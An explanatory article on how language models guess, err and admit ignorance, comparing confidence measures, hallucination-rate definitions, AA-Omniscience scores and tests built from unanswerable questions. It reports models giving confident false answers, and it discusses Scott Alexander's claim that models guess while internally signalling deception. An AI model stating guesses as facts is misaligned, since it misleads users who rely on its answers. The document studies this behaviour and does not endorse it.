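# Guessing, Mistakes and Admitting Ignorance: How Language Models Answer Questions Beyond Their Training

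## What counts as a guess, a mistake and an admission of ignorance

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When people ask them factual questions, their replies sometimes contain statements that are fluent, specific and false. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, though some writers dispute the term. At other times the reply is an admission of ignorance, such as "I don't know."

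Developers train such a model in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token in text from many sources. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody labels the sentences as true or false; according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the model is trained only on examples of fluent language. The text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. This stage typically involves learning from people's feedback, according to *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, and developers also use it to reduce false statements.

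*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of specialist knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, illustrates its grading with an obscure question about how much heat burning coal coke releases (its "higher heating value"), in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. One sample reply declines to answer, on the ground that the exact value needs checking in a source or table. Another gives 28.0, which is wrong.

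A single reply of 28.0 doesn't show whether a model is guessing or mistaken. If it gives 28.0, then 26.4 and 22.1 when somebody repeats the question, it is guessing. If it gives 28.0 every time and rates its confidence at 95%, it is treating a falsehood as a fact.

A guess is an answer that a model or a person gives even though its own signals indicate that the answer is unlikely to be right. It is still a guess if it turns out to be correct. An ordinary mistake is a false answer given with high confidence. Declining means saying "I don't know" or otherwise giving no answer, which research papers call abstention.

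Several research groups make a similar distinction under other names. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reserves "confabulation" for answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, because they change with irrelevant details such as the program's random seed. For example, when asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one, under identical instructions. The paper distinguishes these answers from errors that a model repeats consistently because its training data contained them. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses "delusion" for false answers with abnormally high confidence. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts false answers by whether the model holds the right information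 and by how certain it is. Its "uninformed guess" is, despite the name, an ordinary mistake, since it means a false answer given with high certainty by a model that lacks the information.

*AbstentionBench* (2025), which tests models on questions they should not answer outright, counts a reply as declining if it says "I am not sure" or points out a fault in the question. A refusal on safety grounds is different from an admission of ignorance, since a model may refuse to explain something it could explain. *Know2Guess* (2026) therefore makes models use one code for "don't know" and another for a policy refusal.

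### Reading a model's confidence

The most direct way to detect a guess is to repeat the question. A chatbot usually picks its tokens partly at random, weighted by the probabilities it has computed, so the same question can get different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

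Farquhar and colleagues measure this scatter with semantic entropy. They draw ten answers and group them by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. In the simplest version, they then compute −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning score 0, an even split between two meanings scores about 0.69, and ten different meanings score about 2.3. In their examples, Llama 2 Chat 70B named Portugal each time as the country whose national music is fado, but described a different function for the protein STARD10 in every sample. The grouping step can fail, as it did when some answers dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. A model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood also scores near zero, so a low score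 rules out a guess but not an ordinary mistake.

Token probabilities take less computation, because the model has to generate only one answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability of the answer's first token, and also the gap between the two most likely first tokens. Such numbers mix doubt about the fact with doubt about the wording. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is uncertain only about how to phrase the capital of France. Scores for whole answers also depend on length, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes.

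Researchers can also ask the model how confident it is. The prompts in *Know2Guess* require a confidence score, a whole number from 0 to 100, with each answer. This works with any chatbot, but the score is generated text like the answer, and *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) warns that it can be a poor match for the model's actual success.

The remaining signals come from inside the model. As it computes an answer, a model passes long lists of numbers, its activations, from layer to layer. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer is right. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* instead describes a method that shifts the activations in a chosen direction and measures how large a shift it takes to flip the response. The model counts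 as uncertain if a small shift is enough.

These signals can disagree. A model could repeat one answer ten times and still state 40% confidence in it, which would make the answer a guess by its stated confidence but not by its consistency. Confidence also comes in degrees, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* uses the one that minimizes the combined number of false answers above it and correct answers below it. Any claim that a model "was guessing" therefore depends on the choice of signal and cut-off.

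A model's confidence figures deserve trust if the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain calibration with a weather forecaster. If she is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance. In the same way, 70% of the answers to which a calibrated model gives 70% confidence are right. A model can be calibrated with very little information. If it assigns equal probability to 365 possible birthdays, it is calibrated about a stranger's birthday, but any single date it prints will nearly always be wrong. Calibration does not determine whether the model prints a date or declines to answer.

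### The claims of "Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations"

In his March 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that models say false things for the same reason students do. His argument depends on separate claims about training, what models know, and people.

Alexander describes pretraining as guessing. Given the words "I went out with my friend Mr.", a model can predict that a surname follows but not which one, and "Smith" is about the best guess it can make. Alexander holds that training rewards correct guesses and doesn't punish incorrect ones, so the rational policy is to guess every time, even when the odds of being right are one in a million. On this account, a model fresh from pretraining always hallucinates when it lacks the answer, and Alexander credits post-training when it later stops. Mathematics determines how pretraining treats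 a wrong prediction, but how later training treats a wrong answer depends on the scoring, which an experimenter can change and then count the guesses that result.

Alexander next claims that the model knows what it is doing. He reports that when researchers observe a model while it hallucinates, they find active features (patterns in its activations) related to deception, so it fails a kind of lie-detector test. He first called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it, arguing that the model has no better answer to hide. He settled on saying that the model gives its real best guess while knowing that it is very unlikely to be right.

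That wording joins two ideas that need different tests. A model might carry a signal of low confidence without anything in it that corresponds to deceiving. To show that a model carries such a signal, researchers have to find one that separates the answers it will get right from those it will get wrong. To show that guessing involves deception, they have to find that a deception detector responds to guesses but not to cases where nobody is deceiving anyone. The post *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector* illustrates the design required. It applies a lie detector to a model's replies to unanswerable questions, explicit requests for lies, and requests for fiction and opinions. A detector that reacts to a short story as it does to a lie has picked up something broader than dishonesty.

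Alexander's last claim is that shame keeps people from making up answers, and that models have no shame. He recalls filling in bubble C on multiple-choice tests whenever he did not know the answer. He never did the equivalent on short-answer questions, although he estimates that "Thomas Edison" would be right for a tenth of all questions about who invented something, and "John Smith" has a tiny chance of being right about anybody. He also never invented whole essays with made-up historians as sources, though he remembers a classmate who did this in a presentation and how embarrassing it was. If he is right, people should guess more when a wrong answer carries no penalty and nobody is watching. Researchers can check this by studying exams and surveys.

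Alexander argues that if models guess because training rewarded guessing, their false answers are evidence of a mismatch between what training rewards and what people want, and poor evidence that the models are stupid. He treats this mismatch as a matter of alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers want.

### Four meanings of "outside the training distribution"

Guessing matters most on questions that training did not equip a model to answer. People often call these questions "outside the training distribution", a phrase that covers four different situations. The distribution is the mix of material in the training data, including how often each thing appears.

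Training coverage means whether, and how often, a fact or a kind of question appears in the training data. A fact may be rare or missing. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question about such a fact from AA-Omniscience, which asks for the year in which the philosopher Paul Redding introduced the phrase "the myth of the endogenously given". Kalai and colleagues give the example of a date that appears only in one obituary. A fact that occurs exactly once in the training data is called a singleton. National capitals, by contrast, appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. All these questions have answers, so a guess can be correct.

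When a question is about an event after the knowledge cutoff, an answer exists but the model could not have learned it. The model needs a search tool or newer data to answer. Jackson and colleagues estimate a "first answerable date" for each question, the month in which the necessary information became public. Fewer than 2% of their questions first became answerable in 2025, so their test measures how models handle obscure facts much more than how they handle recent ones.

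Some questions have no answer because they ask about something that does not exist or omit a detail the answer depends on. More training data would not make them answerable. Any specific reply is wrong, however plausible, so the model's best response is to decline or explain the problem with the question.

The kind of question may also be unlike those in training, even if every fact involved is familiar. Engineers call this distribution shift, and it can make the confidence signals less reliable as well as the answers. Farquhar and colleagues tested a classifier that predicts a model's errors from its activations, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions.

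Some failures fit none of these descriptions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, although the question contains the information needed to answer it. In their later paper, they attribute such errors to models handling text as tokens rather than letters.

A model's knowledge boundary is the line between the questions it can answer reliably and those it cannot, whereas coverage describes its training data. The boundary's position depends on the test. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if at least one wording of the question produces the right answer, and separately classes the facts that the model gets right under every wording. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, also distinguishes what a model's weights contain from what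 tests manage to elicit. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) found that several models gave some false answers despite having the required knowledge. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the fact was missing from the training data.

### Scoring a hundred questions

Tests of factual knowledge commonly sort replies as right, wrong or declined. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA test, describes the ideal as getting as many questions right as possible while not attempting those on which the model lacks confidence. How close a model appears to come to this ideal depends heavily on how its score is calculated. Suppose three models each take a test of 100 questions.

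| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 30 | 57 | 90 |
| Wrong | 20 | 37 | 8 |
| Declined | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| Accuracy (right, of all questions) | 30% | 57% | 90% |
| Error rate (wrong, of all questions) | 20% | 37% | 8% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 29% | 86% | 80% |
| Wrong, of questions attempted | 40% | 39% | 8% |

Each of the last three rows has been called a "hallucination rate". OpenAI uses the phrase for the error rate. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson and colleagues divide wrong answers by all questions the model did not get fully right. *KGHaluBench* (2026), for one of its two rates, divides them by the questions the model attempted. Model A's hallucination rate is therefore 20%, 29% or 40%, depending on the definition. The ranking of the models also changes, with A doing far better than B on the *AA-Omniscience* definition but marginally worse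 among attempted questions.

The AA-Omniscience rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, so a model that rarely gives false answers can still have a high rate. Model C gives 8 false answers in 100, fewer than either of the others, but its rate is 80% because it fails to answer just 10 questions correctly and gives false answers to 8 of them. The error rate measures how often a chatbot will tell someone something false.

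Any single overall score implies a penalty for wrong answers. Accuracy has a penalty of zero, so guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". The Omniscience Index, the main score used by Jackson and colleagues, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, which gives A 10 points, B 20 and C 82. If each wrong answer lost 3 points instead of 1, A would fall to −30 and B to −54, and a model that declined every question would beat both with 0. A overtakes B once the penalty passes about 1.6 points, so which of the two is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked.

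A model can take the penalty for a wrong answer into account only if it knows what the penalty is. Kalai and colleagues call a test an open rubric if it tells the test-taker how wrong answers and declined questions are scored. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and declining scores nothing, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) on average. That is positive only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), so a model should answer when its confidence is above 50% if *L* is 1, and above 75% if *L* is 3. AA-Omniscience is only partly open, because its instructions tell models that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer but not by how much.

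These figures don't separate guesses from ordinary mistakes. Model A's 20 wrong answers could all be guesses or all be ordinary mistakes, and a tester can distinguish them only by using the confidence signals. The counts also don't measure over-declining, which is when a model declines a question it would have answered correctly. Models A and B are right on about 60% of the questions they attempt, so A's 50 declined questions may include many that it could have answered. To find out, a tester has to make the model answer them.

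## Obscure facts: whether stronger models decline more often

Stronger models answer a larger share of obscure questions correctly, but they don't consistently decline more of the questions they can't answer. Among the most knowledgeable models of 2026, some give a false answer to nearly nine in ten of the questions they don't get right, while others do so for half or fewer. How often a model declines these questions seems to depend more on how its developer post-trained it than on how much it knows.

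"Stronger" can mean that a model is larger, that it knows more facts, or that it does better across a wide range of tasks. These usually go together, but each relates differently to how often a model declines to answer.

### The 2024 finding that newer models avoid fewer questions

In 2024 the best-known evidence suggested that stronger models decline to answer less often. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, studied OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models, and BLOOM, a family built by an international group of researchers. Within each family, they compared small models with large ones, and models that had only been pretrained with models post-trained to follow instructions. They tested the models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, each at a range of difficulties.

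The researchers sorted every reply as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Early models often avoided the question, but avoidance fell as developers enlarged and post-trained the models, and it almost disappeared in GPT-4. The larger models got more questions right, but they also replaced many avoidant replies with plausible wrong answers. As questions got harder, the share of avoidant replies rarely rose faster than the share of wrong ones, so the models were not reserving avoidance for the hard questions.

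The "avoidant" category included "I don't know", but also any text that couldn't be read as an answer. Most avoidant replies from models without post-training were of the second kind. Such a model continues a passage, so it may follow a question with another question or wander off the subject. Post-training taught models to respond to what people ask, which removed these accidental non-answers along with any real admissions of ignorance. The replies therefore don't support the conclusion that small, early models recognized their ignorance and later ones lost the ability. The study is good evidence that the post-training of that period produced models that nearly always answer, but weak evidence about whether size makes a model less willing to admit ignorance.

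Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of newer models, including OpenAI's o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, also attempting tasks beyond their ability instead of declining. The researchers describe the examples as anecdotal, and hand-picked cases can't show how often a model does this. The models are also about two years old, and developers have since changed how they train models to handle questions they can't answer.

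### A test built from specialist questions

AA-Omniscience is better suited to the question, because all of its questions have answers and most concern facts that only a specialist would know. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, the question of which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had many possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about how much a copper mine would produce at a given copper price.

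Jackson and colleagues also tested the questions on models from many laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult. The accuracy figures are therefore low partly by design, and they are a poor guide to how often a chatbot errs on everyday questions.

The models have no search tool and must answer from memory. They are told to answer only if they are confident. Chatbot users rarely give that instruction, so a model may well decline less often in ordinary use than on the test. A separate model grades the replies as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. They ran each model through the questions once, because scores barely changed when they repeated the test ten times on a sample of models.

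In the first results, from November 2025, models rarely followed the instruction to hold back. No model answered more than 39% of the questions correctly, yet 35 of the 36 attempted at least 65%, and the other attempted 42%. Only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones.

Jackson and colleagues compared these scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time combined ten tests of reasoning, coding and other skills. General ability did not reliably predict knowledge or a low hallucination rate, which here means wrong answers as a share of the questions a model did not get fully right. MiniMax M2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored well on the index but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a modest reputation for general tasks, did better on AA-Omniscience than several newer, more capable models.

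Size is more clearly linked to knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on the test correlates strongly with model size. A model's size is its number of parameters, or weights, and a model with more of them can store more facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that xAI's Grok 4 led on accuracy because of its scale, which Elon Musk had put at 3 trillion parameters. Anthropic's Claude models did well because of their low hallucination rates, and Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest rate of all.

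### Knowledge and guessing in eleven results

The share of all questions that a model answered falsely can be calculated from its accuracy and hallucination rate. If a model is right on 57% of questions and gives false answers to 86% of the rest, its error rate is 0.86 × 43%, or 37%. The figures below all come from the original 6,000 questions, and the models are in order of accuracy.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Wrong, of all questions | Declined or partly right |
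|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) | 37% | 96% | 60% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (July 2026) | 37% | 84% | 53% | 10% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43% | 94% | 53% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 36% | 20% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 22% | 23% |
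| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 88% | 39% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |

The results for the 2025 models other than Gemini 3 Pro come from Jackson and colleagues. The figures for GPT-5.5 and the hallucination rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from Artificial Analysis (2026). The figures for the two DeepSeek V4 models come from Artificial Analysis (2026), published in April. The last two columns, the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus, and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were calculated from the published scores. Some rows don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

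The hallucination rate doesn't fall as accuracy rises. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of these eleven models and gives a false answer to 86% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, while Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest accuracy and does so for 26%. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have similar accuracy, but their hallucination rates are 36% and 94%. The developer predicts the rate better than accuracy does, since the three Claude models are all below 50% and the OpenAI and DeepSeek models are all above 80%. Google's two models differ sharply, so the behaviour can change from one release to the next.

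GPT-5.5 had a lower error rate than GPT-5, even though it was no better at admitting ignorance. Both models gave false answers to most of the questions they failed, and GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was slightly higher. But GPT-5.5 knew more and failed far fewer questions, so it gave false answers to 37% of all questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

On a version of the original leaderboard from about September 2026, Artificial Analysis reported the two lowest hallucination rates for very small models. MiniCPM5-1B, which has around a billion parameters, had a rate of 1%, and G9v3-3B had a rate of 12%. Models this small know few obscure facts, but they can score this well by declining almost every question, even if they can't tell which ones they could answer. They show that developers can train even a weak model to decline, and that a low hallucination rate is not by itself a sign of self-knowledge.

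### The latest scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that contained errors or ambiguities. Most models score lower as a result, so the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

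At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The net score, formerly called the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%.

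Carbon and Fable 5.1 have similar net scores, but Carbon gives fewer full answers. Its net score and hallucination rate together imply that it answers about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly, and leaves the remaining 37% or so unanswered or only partly answered. Fable 5.1 answers 68% correctly, and its net score implies that it answers about 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. When Carbon gives a full answer, it is right about 93% of the time, against about 76% for Fable 5.1. Carbon's caution loses it up to 9 right answers in every hundred questions and avoids 17 wrong ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

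Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) described Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, but this confuses the net score with the hallucination rate, on which Argon does better. Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can't be above 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, this means Argon answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and left about half of the test, or more, without a full answer. Some of that may be over-declining, but we can't tell how much from its published scores.

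Carbon also leads the current version of the Intelligence Index, with 59 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra. So the model with the highest score for general ability is also one of the most willing to decline. This evidence is less independent than the 2025 comparison, however, because the Intelligence Index now includes AA-Omniscience. Five per cent of the overall score depends on the hallucination rate, so a model that lowers its rate by 20 points by declining more often gains one point on the Index, as much as Carbon's lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

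The trend over the past year is still encouraging. On the original 6,000 questions, the best net score rose from 4.8 for Claude 4.1 Opus to 13 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, then to 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 44 for GPT-6 Astra. A model can raise its net score by learning more facts or by giving fewer false answers, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

### Models that know about the same amount

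From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, knowledge grew but the tendency to decline stayed the same. The Decoder reported that the new model's accuracy at launch was 53%, against 39% for the previous leaders, while its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The newer model gave fewer false answers overall because it answered more questions correctly. Google DeepMind (2025) also found that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than its predecessor's on FACTS Parametric, which tests what a model can answer from memory.

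The next release did the reverse. Artificial Analysis later listed similar accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro (56%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (55%), but the hallucination rate dropped by 38 percentage points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Per hundred questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave about 17 fewer wrong answers and one fewer right answer.

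Gemini 3 Pro was right on about 59% of the questions it answered fully. If the new model had declined at random, it would have withheld about 24 right answers along with the 17 wrong ones. The actual loss of right answers was small, which suggests that the new model declined selectively, on questions it would have got wrong. The totals don't rule out that Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped giving more right answers and learned enough new facts to replace them, but that would be a considerable coincidence.

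The Chinese developer DeepSeek updated V4 Flash in July 2026, and in this case the model's size is also known to have stayed the same, at 284 billion parameters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that accuracy stayed at 37% while the hallucination rate fell by 11 points to 84%. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* describes the update as a fine-tune, meaning further training of an existing model, and reports that its score on the Intelligence Index rose from 40 to 50. The updated model is therefore stronger at general tasks and gives fewer false answers, but does not know more obscure facts. The improvement is modest, because the model still gives wrong answers to most of the questions it does not get right.

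Models of similar size and knowledge can hallucinate at very different rates. On KGHaluBench, two small models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, with about 8 and 9 billion parameters, both score 38.8% for knowledge, but their hallucination rates are 30.0% and 58.7%. KGHaluBench and AA-Omniscience calculate hallucination rates differently, so their figures can't be compared. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA shows a similar gap in hallucination rates at nearly equal accuracy.

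Size is a poor explanation in other comparisons too. A Hacker News commenter, aesthesia, pointed out that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 hallucinates much less often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has twice as many parameters. V4 Flash, with less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.2, had the highest hallucination rate of the three, so the rate neither rose nor fell steadily with size. The two DeepSeek models differ greatly in size, but both declined to answer less often than GLM-5.2, which points to something in how DeepSeek trains its models.

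These comparisons don't prove that post-training alone makes the difference, because Gemma and Llama also differ in their pretraining data, and developers seldom publish everything they changed between releases. The DeepSeek update is the strongest evidence, since it changed an existing model. Still, the comparisons make it unlikely that a model's knowledge or size determines how often it declines.

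### Long answers, conversations and web search

One-line questions are easy to grade, but people also ask chatbots for explanations and then ask follow-up questions. *HalluHard* (Fan et al., 2026) starts with 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research papers and computer code, and extends each into a three-turn conversation. The models had to cite a source for their factual claims, and an automated judge searched the web to check whether the source existed and supported the claim.

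Within the GPT-5 and Claude families, the more capable models made fewer unsupported claims. This fits the fall in error rates on AA-Omniscience. Greater legal knowledge can reduce the number of invented cases even if a model is no more likely to decline when it doesn't know one. Web search also helped, but about 30% of the content still failed the check in the best combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search.

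A model with access to search has to find and read a source instead of remembering a fact, which brings its own errors. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on 4,326 searches for the New York Times. According to The Decoder, the summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of right answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. One summary linked to the correct tourism page but named the wrong river beside Goldsboro, North Carolina. Google disputes the method, and Oumi checked the answers with its own AI model, which can make mistakes. Even so, right answers without support in their sources suggest that a model can still rely on its memory when it has access to search.

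Fan and colleagues also found that models tended to refuse questions about wholly invented items, but guessed about real items with little documentation. Models seem to recognize a name as unknown more easily if they have never seen it than if they have seen it a few times in training. For example, a model may connect an obscure court case with the right country and area of law, and then fill in a ruling that it never learned. If this pattern is general, learning a little about a subject could make a model more likely to guess.

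### Why hallucination rates cover different questions

This pattern makes models' hallucination rates hard to compare, because the rate leaves out the questions a model gets right. A stronger model gets more right, so its rate is based on fewer, usually harder questions. Even when two models take the same test, their rates therefore cover different questions.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model knows the answers to some questions, finds others half-familiar, and finds the rest unfamiliar. Two models follow the same policy, and all their guesses are wrong. They answer every question they know the answer to, and guess on 80% of the half-familiar questions and 20% of the unfamiliar ones.

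| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 | 60 |
| Half-familiar | 20 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar | 60 | 10 |
| False answers | 28 | 26 |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 35% | 65% |

The stronger model has a much higher hallucination rate, although it treats each kind of question just as the weaker one does and gives slightly fewer false answers. It has learned enough that most of the unfamiliar questions are now known or half-familiar, and it guesses far more often on half-familiar questions than on unfamiliar ones. Different numbers can reverse the bias. If most of the questions a stronger model still doesn't know are so obscure that they are wholly unfamiliar to it, its rate will fall without any change in policy.

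The rate can even rise when a model becomes more useful, giving more right answers and no more false ones. Model A in the earlier example of three models had a hallucination rate of 29%, with 30 right answers, 20 false ones and 50 questions declined. Suppose further training teaches it the answers to 30 of the questions it declined. It now gives 60 right answers and 20 false ones and declines 20 questions, so its rate rises to 50%.

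The error rate avoids this problem, but it depends on both how much a model knows and how often it declines when it doesn't know, so it can't show whether a model has become better at declining. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have lower error rates than GPT-5 mainly because they know more. A low error rate is still a good reason to choose a chatbot, provided the chatbot also answers enough questions to be useful.

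For these reasons, the gap between Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26% and GPT-5.5's 86% is poor evidence that knowledge makes models guess. The two models failed very different sets of questions. Comparisons between equally accurate models, such as the two Gemini models, are more reliable because both models failed the same number of questions. The questions themselves may still differ, since one model could know more law and the other more medicine.

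### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair test would compare models on the same failed questions. A tester would first make two models answer every question several times, with no option to decline, then group the questions both got wrong into one set and those both got right into another. The tester would then ask all of these questions again and allow the models to decline. On the first set, the better model is the one that declines more. Any question declined in the second set counts as over-declining. The second set is needed because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on the first.

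Both models also need the same instructions, with an open rubric that states the penalty for a wrong answer. A tester could repeat the test with several penalties to see whether a model adjusts to them or has a fixed tendency to answer or decline.

To find out what causes the differences, developers would have to vary one thing at a time. They could measure the effect of size by comparing models of several sizes with the same training data and post-training, and the effect of post-training by giving one pretrained model several kinds of it. Zhou and colleagues came close to this design by comparing models within families, but they counted irrelevant text as avoidance, and few of their tasks depended on obscure facts. In the DeepSeek update, the later training changed while size and accuracy stayed the same. The only missing data are forced answers, which would show which facts each version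 knew.

AA-Omniscience could supply part of such a test without new questions. Every model already gets the same questions, so Artificial Analysis could compare a group of models on only those that they all failed. Forcing models to answer the questions they declined would require another run, which would be most useful for cautious models like Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon got nearly all of these questions wrong, its low hallucination rate would reflect good judgement about what it knows. If it got many right, the rate would partly reflect a habit of withholding useful answers.

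## Questions with no answer: invented things, missing details and false premises

Questions with no answer let testers compare models on the same items without giving an advantage to models that know more. Larger models don't reliably decline these questions more often than smaller ones, and in some families they decline less often. In a small test, a few models from late 2026 decline nearly all the unanswerable questions and still attempt nearly all the answerable ones. Other recent models either answer questions they should decline or decline questions they could have answered.

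Questions can be unanswerable for several reasons. "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?" asks about a term that researchers made up. Researchers also deleted all but the last sentence of a school maths problem, leaving "How many bolts in total does it take?" The reasoning model s1.1 assumed this was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. "When did George Orwell write 'The Adventures of Tom Sawyer'?" has a false premise, since Mark Twain wrote the book, but the small open model OLMo 7B replied that Orwell began it in 1938. Other questions have an answer that the model can't know. For example, a model without web search can't know the current audience score of the latest season of *The Rings of Power* if the score changed after the model's training data ended. Qwen 2.5 32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, handled that question well by explaining that it had no live access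 and suggesting where to look.

### How AbstentionBench judges a reply

The examples that s1.1, OLMo and Qwen answered come from *AbstentionBench*, the broadest test of this kind. It has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, mixed with answerable ones to detect models that decline every question. Besides the types above, it includes questions that nobody can answer yet, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics, and questions of opinion. The researchers tested 20 models, most of them from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about today's best models.

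A model can decline to answer in many ways, so the researchers used another model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply declined, given the question. Asking for a missing detail counts as declining, and so does giving an approximate answer with a warning that it may be out of date. The researchers labelled 300 replies by hand and used half of them to refine the judge. On the other half, it agreed with their labels 88% of the time, but it missed about one in six of the replies that did decline. Small differences between models could therefore come from the judge's mistakes.

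### Model size and missing information

Size made little difference among Meta's three Llama 3.1 models, although the largest has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest. On average across the datasets, the 8-billion-parameter model declined 66% of the questions it should have declined, the 70-billion model 64%, and the 405-billion model 68%. Accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 70% to 74% from the smallest model to the largest.

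The averages hide large differences between types of question. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 91% of school maths problems with details removed, but only 53% of questions with false premises. Models that solved more of the complete maths problems also declined more of the incomplete ones, but on FreshQA, a set of questions about current affairs, the more accurate models declined fewer of the questions that had become unanswerable.

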